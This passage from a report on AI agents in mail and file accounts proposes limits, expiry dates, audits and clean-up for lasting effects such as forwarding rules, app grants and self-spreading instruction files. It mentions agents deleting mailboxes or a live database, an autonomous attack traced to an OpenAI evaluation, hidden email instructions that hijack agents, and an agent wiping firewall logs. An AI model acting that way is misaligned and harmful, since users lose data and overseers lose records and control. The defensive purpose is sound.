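|---|---|---|
| Residue | Messages moved to the archive | An email to an outsider |
| Standing instruction | A private filing rule | A rule that has forwarded mail to an outsider |
| Standing access | A shared folder that nobody has opened | An app that has already copied the mailbox |
| Self-propagating effect | An instruction file with two known copies that no agent has used | A worm that has published stolen data |

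An effect can move from the left column to the right without changing category. The shared folder moves to the right column when the bookkeeper opens it and reads something confidential, even though the permission has not changed.

Persistence would be a poor basis for deciding when an agent should ask for approval. Under Waghmare and Sufi's suggested policy, an agent can take R1 actions and tell the user afterwards, but it should never take R4 actions on its own. Ranking the same actions by persistence would restrict a private filing rule more than an email containing the company's accounts, which seems backwards. Reversibility is more useful before an action, when someone can still prevent it, while persistence is more useful afterwards, when the owner can use it to see whether there is anything left to stop.

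The two schemes are most alike on access. Connecting an expenses app is standing access and at least R3, so it ranks fairly high in both. Waghmare and Sufi also come close to recognising standing instructions in one of their exceptions. A company can lower the class of a file edit to R1 if it saves the earlier version first, but the saved copy doesn't justify a lower class for any automation the edit triggers. If an agent edits a file that tells other agents how to handle invoices, restoring the old version won't recall the invoices they have already sent.

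Both schemes also depend on the service involved. In Waghmare and Sufi's browser tests, reopening a closed tab recovered unsaved text from a simple form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Gmail and Outlook treat connected apps differently after a password change. A label that comes with a tool can't fully capture either difference, so someone has to check what the particular service does.

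## Permissions for each category

An agent can leave behind only what its permissions let it create. Persistence is more useful for choosing what to limit than for deciding when an agent should ask for approval. Limits can cover where residue goes, how long a standing instruction runs, who can use standing access, or how far a self-propagating effect can spread.

The cases so far suggest these defaults, which are a proposal and not a standard that any service follows:

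| Category | Default | When to allow more |
|---|---|---|
| Residue | Drafts and private copies are fine; the agent asks before content reaches outsiders | The user has named the recipient and seen the content |
| Standing instruction | No permission to change rules unless the task needs it; every new rule has an end date | The user asked for a permanent rule |
| Standing access | Narrow, short-lived access for the agent, with no power to let others in | The user or an administrator grants the access personally |
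| Self-propagating effect | Refusal | An administrator has approved it and can stop every copy |

### Drafts and sent messages

Agents can usually write drafts without asking, because a bad draft does nothing until somebody sends it. Google takes this approach in its server for connecting agents to Gmail. An agent can search mail, read threads, change labels and create drafts, but the server has no tool for sending, so the user has to open Gmail and send drafts from there.

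The server's permission allows more than its tools do. Users have to let the agent's software read mail and "manage drafts and send emails," and Google lists no Gmail permission that covers drafts without sending. Another program that obtained the same token could therefore send mail.

Microsoft 365's permission to read and write mail doesn't include sending, according to the table in Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy will block 8 additional permissions* (2026), so an app with only that permission can't send mail, whatever tools it has. The permission does include deleting messages. In Gmail, only the broadest permission allows immediate, permanent deletion. If the user whose OpenClaw agent deleted more than 200 emails had connected it with a narrower permission, the messages should have gone to the trash first.

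Microsoft's agent tools are also less restrictive than Google's. The *Work IQ Mail reference (preview)* lists tools for sending mail, replying to everyone and deleting messages. If a company wants a person to check emails before they go out, it may have to add that step itself.

Cloudflare's *Actions*, the documentation for a framework for building agents, describes how a developer can require approval for an action only when it has certain inputs, such as a recipient outside the company. The request can wait for days, and the agent resumes once somebody approves it. If the action is sending an email to ask a supplier for a missing invoice number, the supplier may have sent the number by then, so the approver should see the latest messages as well as the draft. Requiring approval is optional in Cloudflare's framework, and the agent has every permission by default.

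Saved copies need a limit too if outsiders can see them. In the PixelLeak case, a coding agent that could save files privately but not publish them would have had to ask the developer or leave the screenshots out.

### Permission to change rules

An assistant can archive this month's invoices without creating a rule, and both Gmail and Microsoft 365 let the owner withhold permission to create one. Gmail has one permission for handling messages and another for changing settings and filters. In Microsoft 365, an app needs permission to change mailbox settings before it can create an inbox rule, and Microsoft lists no alternative.

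These permissions are still broad. Microsoft's permission also covers settings such as automatic replies, and neither service has a separate permission for rules that only file mail. An assistant that can create a filing rule can therefore also create one that deletes every message.

Developers can make up for this by offering the agent a narrower tool, such as one that creates only filing rules with an end date. NIST's workshop summary has a category for such "constrained" write access, though it doesn't recommend which changes to allow. For now, neither Google's Gmail server nor Microsoft's preview mail tools include a tool for creating rules. Microsoft's Copilot can create them in Outlook, but it asks the user to confirm each one.

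Microsoft also blocks automatic forwarding outside the organisation by default, including by inbox rule, and returns the blocked message to its sender with an error notice. If the assistant created a rule that forwards invoices to an outside bookkeeper, the rule would appear in the user's list but the copies wouldn't arrive. The block doesn't affect forwarding to colleagues or rules that hide or delete mail, which are the most common kind in Proofpoint's recent figures.

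Administrators can exempt particular people from the block on automatic mail forwarding, such as an employee with a good reason to forward mail (Office 365 for IT Pros, *Microsoft Clamps Down on Automatic Mail Forwarding in Exchange Online*, 2020). However, the exemption applies to the person rather than to a single forwarding rule, so the employee's assistant could also forward other mail.

An end date limits how long a forgotten rule can run. Microsoft's list of the usual fields for apps creating a rule includes its name, conditions, actions and on/off setting, but no expiry date. The agent's software could delete the rule later, but it would need to keep its permission to change settings until then, which would mean months of standing access for a temporary rule. Outlook allows a date condition inside the rule, which avoids this problem.

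### The agent's own access

The standard advice on OAuth is to keep access narrow and tokens hard to reuse. The IETF, which publishes internet standards, gives its main guidance in *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*. WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, summarises the recommended practice as requesting only the permissions an app needs and limiting each access token to a specific resource.

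The Model Context Protocol, through which many agents reach their tools, has similar rules. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) says the company is adding support for the July revision across its Claude products. The protocol's *Authorization* (2026) says a client should request only the permissions it needs and ask for more when a server refuses a call. Servers must reject tokens issued for other servers, so a token for a calendar server does not work on a mail server.

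Authorisation is optional in the protocol, and the rules for it don't cover tools that run on the user's own computer, which take their credentials from the environment. A client's permissions also tend to accumulate, because when it asks for a new one, it should request its earlier ones again so that it doesn't lose them. An assistant that needed to change mailbox settings once in March could easily still have that permission in June.

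Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also recommends short-lived access tokens. For apps that can't store a secret securely, it requires services to replace the refresh token after each use. These measures reduce the harm from a stolen token but don't end a connection that the user has forgotten.

A one-off task may not need a refresh token. The assistant could sort this month's invoices with a single access token, although the recorded grant might remain. A program that checks for invoices every night needs lasting access. The Agentic AI Foundation says refresh tokens are particularly important for agents because they can continue working long after the user's initial interaction with them. The length of access should therefore depend on the task, since giving both jobs lasting access would give the one-off job more than it needs.

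Even a few hours can be too long for a powerful permission to last. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes a company's live database using a permission the user granted three hours earlier. The deletion goes ahead because the token is still valid. The protocol has a standard way for a server to request more permission, but none for it to check whether the user is still there.

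### Broad permissions with a central policy

Work IQ, Microsoft's newer service for connecting agents to Microsoft 365, uses a different design, which Microsoft calls "policy over scopes." An agent gets up to four broad permissions, and a central policy determines what it can do. According to Microsoft (2026), the policy engine checks every request, taking into account who the user is, what the request would do and what data it involves.

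A central policy could in principle make distinctions that permissions can't, such as allowing a filing rule but refusing one that forwards mail. An administrator can also tighten it without asking every user to reconnect. But mistakes in the policy matter more because the token allows so much, and users can't tell from a broad permission what the agent will be able to do in practice.

The defaults seem fairly strict. TrueFoundry, a company whose software connects to Work IQ, says that agents can't change anything until an administrator enables it. Work IQ also blocks the areas for sign-in methods and app identities, which should prevent an agent from registering a phone for the second sign-in step or adding a secret to an existing app. Intruders did both in earlier cases. But inbox rules belong to the user's own area, which is open by default, so an administrator who enables changes there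 might allow new rules without meaning to.

Google Cloud's *Control MCP use with Identity and Access Management* describes a simpler control that lets administrators block any tool that does more than read data. It works well for an agent that only answers questions, but it would block too much for the invoice assistant, since archiving a message and creating a permanent rule both change data.

### A separate identity

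Many agents act as the user. Microsoft's Work IQ, for example, runs requests as the signed-in user and doesn't support access by an app alone. The audit log may then attribute the agent's changes to the user, as with the shared folder that the user had never touched.

Microsoft (2025) also offers the alternative in its Agent 365 service, where an agent can have its own user identity. The service sends a notice when somebody creates or deletes such an identity. The Hacker News' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026) reports that OpenAI's "specialist" Dots agents will also have their own identities and credentials.

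Giving the agent a separate identity makes the log clearer and lets an administrator disable the agent without locking out the user. The agent can also have less access than the user, such as one folder instead of the whole mailbox. But the identity is a form of standing access, and resetting the user's password won't end it. If a company creates one for a two-week project, somebody has to remove it afterwards. The notice of the identity's creation would be a good place to name that person and the removal date.

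A rule that every agent must have its own identity is harder to enforce for personal assistants. The Hacker News, in an article written from a vendor's viewpoint, describes agents that sign in with an employee's saved passwords, so they look like the employee to the company's systems. The rule can't do much about an agent nobody has reported.

### Letting in other people and apps

An assistant shouldn't normally be able to give anyone else access, because a folder it shares with a bookkeeper, for example, stays shared even if the assistant's own access ends with the task. Users can share the folder themselves in less than a minute, and will then at least know that it is shared.

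Gmail already comes close to this for mailboxes. Its permission for managing who can use a mailbox is available only to administrators of organisations, so an app that an ordinary user connects can't get it. Microsoft's preview mail tools don't include a tool for delegation. These limits apply only to mail, so a company that wants the same protection for shared files has to check those permissions separately.

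Connecting another app is the other common way to create standing access. In organisations that use the default consent policy, Microsoft no longer lets users approve most apps that read mail or change mailbox settings. An administrator has to approve them, except for popular mail programs such as Apple Mail and Thunderbird. Topedia dates these restrictions to November 2025, and Microsoft (2026) announced in May that it would restrict more permissions in June, including ones for contacts and tasks.

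These changes apply only to new approvals. An accounting program that an employee connected in 2024 can keep reading mail under its existing permissions, but a colleague who tries to connect the same program today may need an administrator's approval. Organisations with their own consent policies aren't affected. The stricter default should slow the growth in connections, but it doesn't remove old ones that people have forgotten.

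Requiring administrator approval also moves the decision to someone who may know less about the task. An administrator may recognise a suspicious app but not know whether the user wanted it for one month's invoices or permanently. Asking for an end date in the request would help.

Some companies may take the decision away from users. Descope, another vendor of sign-in software, describes an official extension to the Model Context Protocol in which company policy determines which servers each agent can reach for each user. Employees see no consent screen, so they can't click through one without reading it, but they also may not realise what their assistant can reach.

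### Limits on spread

Refusing self-propagating effects by default makes sense, but an agent can't always recognise them. Copying a paragraph from one project page to another looks like ordinary editing, and only the behaviour of other assistants shows whether the paragraph will keep spreading.

Limits on where an agent can write don't depend on recognising what it writes. An assistant could be allowed to read shared instruction files but not change them, and a coding agent could prepare a package for a person to publish. A company that wants the same notice on every project page could put it in a template, so no agent has to copy it.

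Limits on recipients work similarly. A reply to a supplier needs one recipient, so a limit of five would rarely interfere. As in the earlier example of phishing from hijacked mailboxes, a limit can make a growing chain shrink. It has to cover a whole day's mail as well as each message, or the agent could get around it by sending more messages.

Permission to send mail isn't on the list of exceptions in Microsoft's default consent policy, so an administrator who wants to review every app that can send mail would need a stricter policy. The new restrictions on contacts should still make it harder for an app to spread as the Google Docs worm did, by emailing everyone in the victim's contacts.

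Google warns that emails can contain hidden instructions for an agent, and advises users not to have agents process mail from unverified sources. That isn't very practical for an assistant that handles invoices, since new suppliers are nearly always unverified. It seems more realistic to let the assistant read such mail but restrict what it can send or share afterwards.

If a chain starts anyway, a central switch may be the quickest way to stop it. Microsoft's *Work IQ MCP overview (preview)* says that when an administrator blocks a tool server, the block applies to every user and agent. The block wouldn't stop agents that reach the same mailboxes some other way.

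### Approval, expiry or later review

There are good arguments for three approaches to lasting changes. An agent could ask before making each change, set each change to expire, or make changes freely and leave the user to review them later.

Asking first is the only one of these options that can prevent a harmful message from going out. The usual objection is that people stop reading the prompts. Shi and DiFranzo argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) that constant approval can lead to habituation, fatigue and superficial consent. Their evidence comes mostly from older research on automation, including work by Buçinca and colleagues showing that people may accept an AI's recommendation when checking it takes more effort than relying on it. This research makes careless approval of agents' requests plausible but doesn't measure how often it happens.

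The intrusion cases also show that a consent page doesn't reliably stop a harmful request. A Vercel employee chose "Allow All," recipients of the Google Docs worm agreed to give an unknown app access, and victims of EvilTokens completed a genuine sign-in for somebody else. These cases can't show what share of people read the page, because they don't include anyone who refused.

The number of prompts also matters. In Waghmare and Sufi's replayed runs, asking before every write would have meant about three interruptions for every two harmless runs. Shi and DiFranzo would instead place checkpoints before changes that are consequential and hard to reverse, where uncertainty is high, or where other people are affected. By those criteria, the assistant should ask before forwarding invoices to an outsider but could file them privately without asking. The prompts' wording probably matters as well,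 because "forward all invoices to this address until 31 December" is much easier to judge than "change mailbox settings."

Public documentation often doesn't make clear when an agent will ask for permission. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents and found that 40 clearly described how the agent's tool use was controlled, but only six clearly showed where the checkpoints were. They deliberately chose detailed documents, so typical ones may be even less clear. Some products may have checkpoints that their documentation doesn't mention.

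Expiry dates work even if no one pays attention when a rule is created, but they can create more prompts later. Suppose an assistant adds three rules a month and the user wants to keep only one of each month's rules. After two years without expiry dates, 48 unwanted rules would be running. If every rule expired after three months, only six would be. But the user would also have to renew the 24 wanted rules every three months, which means answering eight questions a month. Approving each new rule would take only three. If renewed rules lasted a year, the user would have about two renewal questions a month.

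An expiry date can also do harm. If a rule that forwards invoices to the bookkeeper stops in December, the user may not find out until a late fee arrives in February. The user needs a warning before a rule ends, and it should come from something that will still be running then.

Leaving everything to later review is the most convenient approach, and it works well for private changes that are easy to undo. If the assistant puts forty invoices in the wrong folder, the user can move them back. Later review works badly for a sent message or a permanent deletion. It also relies on the user knowing there is something to review.

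### When the user wants a lasting change

All of these limits could annoy people who want lasting changes, which are often the reason for having an assistant. Someone who says "always put invoices in this folder" has given a standing instruction. Asking them to confirm it would add little, and having it expire after three months would go against what they asked for.

The "asked for" attribute can separate these cases. If the user asked for a permanent rule, the assistant can create one without an end date. If the request was about this month's invoices, any rule should expire at the end of the month. If the user didn't ask for a rule but the assistant thinks one would be useful, it can suggest one when it reports back.

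A user's request for one lasting change doesn't authorize other lasting changes that would make it easier. "Always send my invoices to the bookkeeper" lets the agent create a forwarding rule, but not install an app that can read the whole mailbox. The software also has to check that the request came from the user, because a supplier's email could contain the same sentence.

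## Checks after the task ends

Even with narrow permissions, an agent will sometimes leave behind a change its user doesn't want. Someone can still find that change after the task ends and prevent further effects. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six security agencies from five countries wrote together, recommends auditing and reversibility after a task as well as human approval during it, but doesn't prescribe a method.

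### Comparing the account before and after

One simple method would be to compare records made before and after the task. Before the agent starts, a program records the account's mailbox rules, app grants, folder permissions and scheduled jobs, along with the notes in the agent's memory. When the task ends, the program makes the same record and lists what changed. Someone then has to undo each change, give it an expiry date, or accept it under their own name.

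If the task was to sort out this month's invoices, the result might look like this:

| What the program records | Before | After | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox rules | 6 | 7, including a new one that forwards invoices to the bookkeeper | Expires at the end of the month |
| Connected apps | 4 | 5, including a new expenses app | Removed |
| Access to the invoices folder | Owner only | Owner and bookkeeper | Accepted by the office manager until June |
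| Scheduled jobs | 1 | 1 | None needed |
| Notes in the agent's memory | 12 | 13, including a new one about copying the bookkeeper on invoice emails | Removed |

The program has to record what each item does as well as its name. If the assistant changed an old rule from moving messages to deleting them, the mailbox would still have six rules with the same names. If the record also shows who accepted each difference, anyone who finds the permission next year will know whom to ask.

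Like any comparison with the state before the task, this one picks up changes that other people made in the meantime. However, few people create rules or connect apps while an assistant is sorting their invoices, and a user who did add a rule can recognise and accept it.

The list should also be short. Bursztein and colleagues found it important to send users few security notifications, so that users know one matters when they see it. Forty archived messages could take up one line that users can click for details.

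### What the comparison misses

A comparison of one account can't find effects in other systems. It would show the forwarding rule but not the copies already in the bookkeeper's mailbox. A check of a company's own accounts would also miss files like the PixelLeak screenshots, most of which were under employees' personal usernames.

Comparing records from before and after the task can also miss effects inside the account. If the agent created a forwarding rule and deleted it ten minutes later, the two records would match even though some mail might have been forwarded. A rule that an intruder added before the task would appear in both records, so it wouldn't count as a difference. CISA's *Identify and Remove Suspicious Email Forwarding Rules* (2025) warns that intruders can hide rules from Outlook and administration tools, so the program's list has to include hidden rules.

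Some effects appear only after the comparison. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a purchase request that times out, although the purchase may already have gone through. Some services, but not all, can report whether a request succeeded or cancel one that is still pending. The request should stay on the list as an open item until someone knows the outcome. A second comparison a day later would also catch changes made by background programs that kept running after the agent stopped.

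### Removing one change without losing others

Another approach is to restore everything to its earlier state. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for agents. It keeps the agent's local files and programs in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, and saves snapshots of them. It can't take a snapshot of an outside service, so it records what it needs to undo each supported change there, such as the original values in a database row. Restoring only the local files could leave a report that no longer matches the database it describes.

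In tests on system and database administration, rollback added only 1% to 3% to task time. It seems well suited to an agent that has gone wrong and needs to start again. After a successful task, though, a full rollback would remove the folder of invoices along with the unwanted rule. Rollback also requires an action that undoes the change, and there generally isn't one for a sent email.

A full rollback becomes riskier the longer someone waits because it also erases later work, as it did in Waghmare and Sufi's file tests. They also tried a more cautious method, which restored the saved copy only if nobody had changed the file since. It left all eight files with later edits as they were, for a person to deal with.

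In another of their tests, an agent saved a change to a code project, and then a colleague saved another. A command meant to undo the agent's change instead removed the colleague's from the current history. A clean-up tool should therefore identify the exact rule, grant or file to remove, because "the last change" may be somebody else's. Undoing a change can also leave something behind. When the researchers deleted a certain kind of database table, an empty internal table remained, so the comparison is worth repeating after the clean-up.

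Such tools still seem uncommon. Ding and colleagues found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works they surveyed, and methods for undoing effects in outside systems were rarer still. They point out that when an agent acts, it has to record what it would need to undo the action. For a mailbox rule, this could be as simple as saving the rule's identifier with the task.

### The order of clean-up

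CERT NZ's *Mitigating the impact of incidents in M365* describes an intruder who uses a stolen password to send spam from an account and creates a rule that forwards its incoming mail. Resetting the password stops the spam but not the forwarding, so someone watching only the outgoing mail would think the problem was over. CERT NZ also tells organisations to stop sharing any files the account shared with outsiders.

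The order of the steps matters because an intruder who still has access can put a deleted rule back. CISA recommends disabling a suspicious rule during the investigation, which stops the leak without destroying the evidence. If the account turns out to be compromised, the administrator blocks sign-in, resets the password, cancels the sessions and notes the forwarding address before deleting the rule. Investigators can then search for other mailboxes that forward to that address, as Microsoft advises. Microsoft also warns administrators not to email the new password to the user, since the intruder may still be reading the mailbox.

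Mandiant's plan for the APT29 intrusions starts with the organisation's own network, where the intruder may have stolen secrets that give access to the cloud accounts. The organisation then replaces sign-in certificates and cloud passwords, and removes the intruder's secrets from apps before cancelling refresh tokens. It reviews mailbox access last, presumably because an intruder who still had an administrator's account could restore any access the review removed.

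Before deleting an effect, the user should generally stop anyone or anything that could recreate it. With an agent, the cause could be a scheduled job or a note in its memory. If the user deletes an unwanted filing rule but leaves a note that says "always file invoices with a rule," the agent may create the rule again next month. CISA similarly warns that an automated process can restore forwarding after someone has removed the forwarding rule and changed the password.

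A well-behaved agent can do some of the clean-up itself, but it needs its access until it has finished. If an administrator cancels that access as soon as the task ends, a temporary rule may remain in place. It would be better to let the agent remove its temporary changes, then cancel its access, and then run the comparison. If the agent is misbehaving, the administrator should cancel its access first.

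### How recovery changed hijackers' behaviour

Bursztein and colleagues provide some evidence that a good recovery process can also discourage damage. They compared 600 hijacked accounts from October 2011 with 575 from November 2012. After Google let owners restore deleted mail, mass deletion fell from 46% to 1.6% of the cases with a changed password. Changes to recovery options, such as the backup phone number or secret question, also fell, from 60% to 21%.

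The study's proposed explanation is that hijackers had been deleting mail to make it harder for victims to warn their contacts, which no longer worked once owners could restore it. This is plausible, but the study has no comparison group. Other defences may have improved over the same 13 months, and hijackers changed tactics. In 2012, for example, some briefly tried to lock owners out by turning on a second sign-in step with the hijacker's own phone number. That could explain part of the fall in changes to recovery options. The study also doesn't give the number of cases with a changed password, so it's unclear how precise the 46% and 1.6% figures are.

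A user's ability to delete a rule won't stop an agent from leaving one behind by accident. It is more likely to deter outsiders who try to manipulate agents with hidden instructions, because they gain less from a change that the owner can quickly reverse. This deterrent doesn't work for leaked information, since nobody can take it back.

Google also found that users preferred restoration to be an optional last step rather than fully automatic. Users of agents may well prefer this too, since they probably want to keep some of what the agent did.

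### One bad rule among 51

Looking for suspicious rules across a whole company is much harder than checking the results of one task. Suppose a company reviews the new mailbox rules in 1,000 accounts, with these assumptions:

- Intruders have taken over 10 of the accounts.
- Users and their assistants have created 50 harmless new rules.
- Intruders have created one rule each in 10% of the accounts they took over, which is Proofpoint's figure for late 2025.

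The company then has 51 new rules to review, and only one is malicious. The other nine compromised accounts have no malicious rule, so even a perfect review of the rules would miss them.

Real reviewers would also make mistakes. If they recognise 90% of bad rules and wrongly suspect 10% of harmless ones, they will on average flag five harmless rules and 0.9 bad ones. Only about 15% of the rules they flag will be bad.

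If break-ins are rarer, there are more harmless rules for each bad one. In 2012 and 2013, Google saw about nine manual hijackings per million active users per day. At that rate, 1,000 accounts would have 0.27 hijackings in 30 days. If the 50 harmless rules also appeared over 30 days, there would be one bad rule for about every 1,850 harmless ones. Google's rate leaves out automated hijacking, and a company that intruders are targeting could have a much higher one.

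Reviewers can do better by looking at more than the rule. Microsoft's *Alert classification for suspicious inbox manipulation rules* tells analysts to check where the rule's creator signed in from, and whether failed sign-ins or other alerts came beforehand. Reviewers could also use this context to find some of the nine accounts without a bad rule.

A harmless email rule created by an assistant might look suspicious to a reviewer. For example, the rule might forward messages containing "invoice" to an outside bookkeeper, and the log might show that it was created from a data centre the user has never connected from. If the rule's record names the task that created it, the reviewer can check what the user asked for.

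The end-of-task comparison is easier because the reviewer knows the task, may have only one or two new rules to consider, and only has to decide whether the user wanted them. It doesn't replace the search for intruders, because the reviewer doesn't know when an intruder's task begins.

### Telling the agent's actions from the user's

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes credentials that name both the agent and its user, so that logs don't attribute the agent's actions to the user. A common format for signed tokens already has a field for the party acting on someone's behalf. With such a token, the log could show that the assistant shared the folder on the office manager's authority.

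A log may not show which task an action belonged to. Suppose an assistant is sorting invoices and preparing a tax return at the same time, and the log shows that it shared a folder with the bookkeeper. It could have done so for either task. Mishra and Sharad (2026) prove in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that if nothing in a log depends on the task, different assignments of actions to tasks can produce exactly the same log, so no later analysis of that log can establish which assignment is right.

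Their solution is a gateway between the agent and its tools that attaches an identifier for the user's delegation to every action. A session number can't replace this identifier, because an agent may need several sessions for one task, and any helper agents have their own. The identifier doesn't show whether the user wanted the action. If a supplier's email tricks the assistant into sharing the folder, the log will still correctly link that action to the invoice task.

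A standing instruction raises a further problem because it keeps acting after the task ends. When a mailbox rule moves a message in June, the agent makes no tool call for the gateway to record, so the rule itself should carry a reference to the task. If the service has no field for this, the agent could put the reference in the rule's name, as in "Invoices, added by assistant on 3 March."

Tracing gets harder when several agents work together. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a log that records one agent's request to an outside service but not which agent assigned the job. The paper suggests measuring the share of actions for which investigators can recover the whole chain.

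Many organisations would probably do badly on these checks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. This figure doesn't support the paper's inference that accountability may be missing in about three-quarters of deployments, because an organisation that can't trace actions in every environment may still be able to trace most of them.

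When an agent acts on another company's systems, the evidence may be split between the two companies. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) recounts how Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, detected and contained an autonomous attack on its systems. OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in the evaluation that had produced the attack. The source became clear only when the two investigations connected, because Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the traffic. Someone who finds an unexplained account or file may likewise not know whom to ask.

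### Who should review

The user usually knows best whether a change was part of the request, but an administrator is more likely to understand what a new app can access. The user's decision is enough for a private filing rule. If a change gives someone access to shared data, the person responsible for that data should decide.

The agent shouldn't be the only one checking its own work. Shi and DiFranzo warn that a checker that uses the same model and evidence may share the agent's blind spots. Of the 63 documents they reviewed, 37 clearly described a record of the agent's actions, but only four clearly described an independent check and only two clearly described a means of recovery. An ordinary program can compare two lists of rules without a model's judgement, and the agent can then explain why it made each change.

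The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the records. The six agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and having a person approve any request to delete them. In one of their hypothetical examples, someone asks an agent to install a security update and "clean up the firewall logs," and the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

People outside the organisation may also need to know about a change. If the assistant sends a supplier the wrong payment date, the user has to send a correction, because the supplier can't see the agent's log or the list of differences. The supplier needs someone to contact if it disagrees.

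### How often to re-approve access

The end-of-task comparison won't catch access that was reasonable at first but is no longer needed. CERT NZ recommends regular reviews of administrators' access, and the six agencies recommend regular audits of changes to agents' privileges, but neither says how often.

If a permission becomes unnecessary at a random time, a review every 90 days will leave it in place for another 45 days on average, and a yearly review will leave it for about six months. But with 90-day reviews, a company with 200 permissions would have to make about 800 decisions a year instead of 200, and people may start approving everything without looking.

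A reasonable compromise might be to review broad access, such as an app's permission to read a whole mailbox, every three months and narrow access, such as one bookkeeper's permission to open one folder, once a year. In Exchange, if reviews are just under 90 days apart, the audit record of a new permission will normally still exist at the next review.

Some events should prompt an immediate review, such as the end of a project, the departure of the bookkeeper, an update that lets an app do more, or the retirement of an agent. *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, part of an Australian Government technical standard, warns that agents can keep their access and continue acting if nobody shuts them down properly. The six agencies also recommend comparing the list of approved agents with the ones actually running, which could reveal an agent that everyone thought had stopped.

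If nobody responds to a request for re-approval, the safest default is probably to suspend the access for a few weeks before deleting it. CISA warns that removing legitimate rules can disrupt a business, and so can removing permissions. If the bookkeeper still needs the folder, they will probably complain, and the owner can restore access without working out the old settings.
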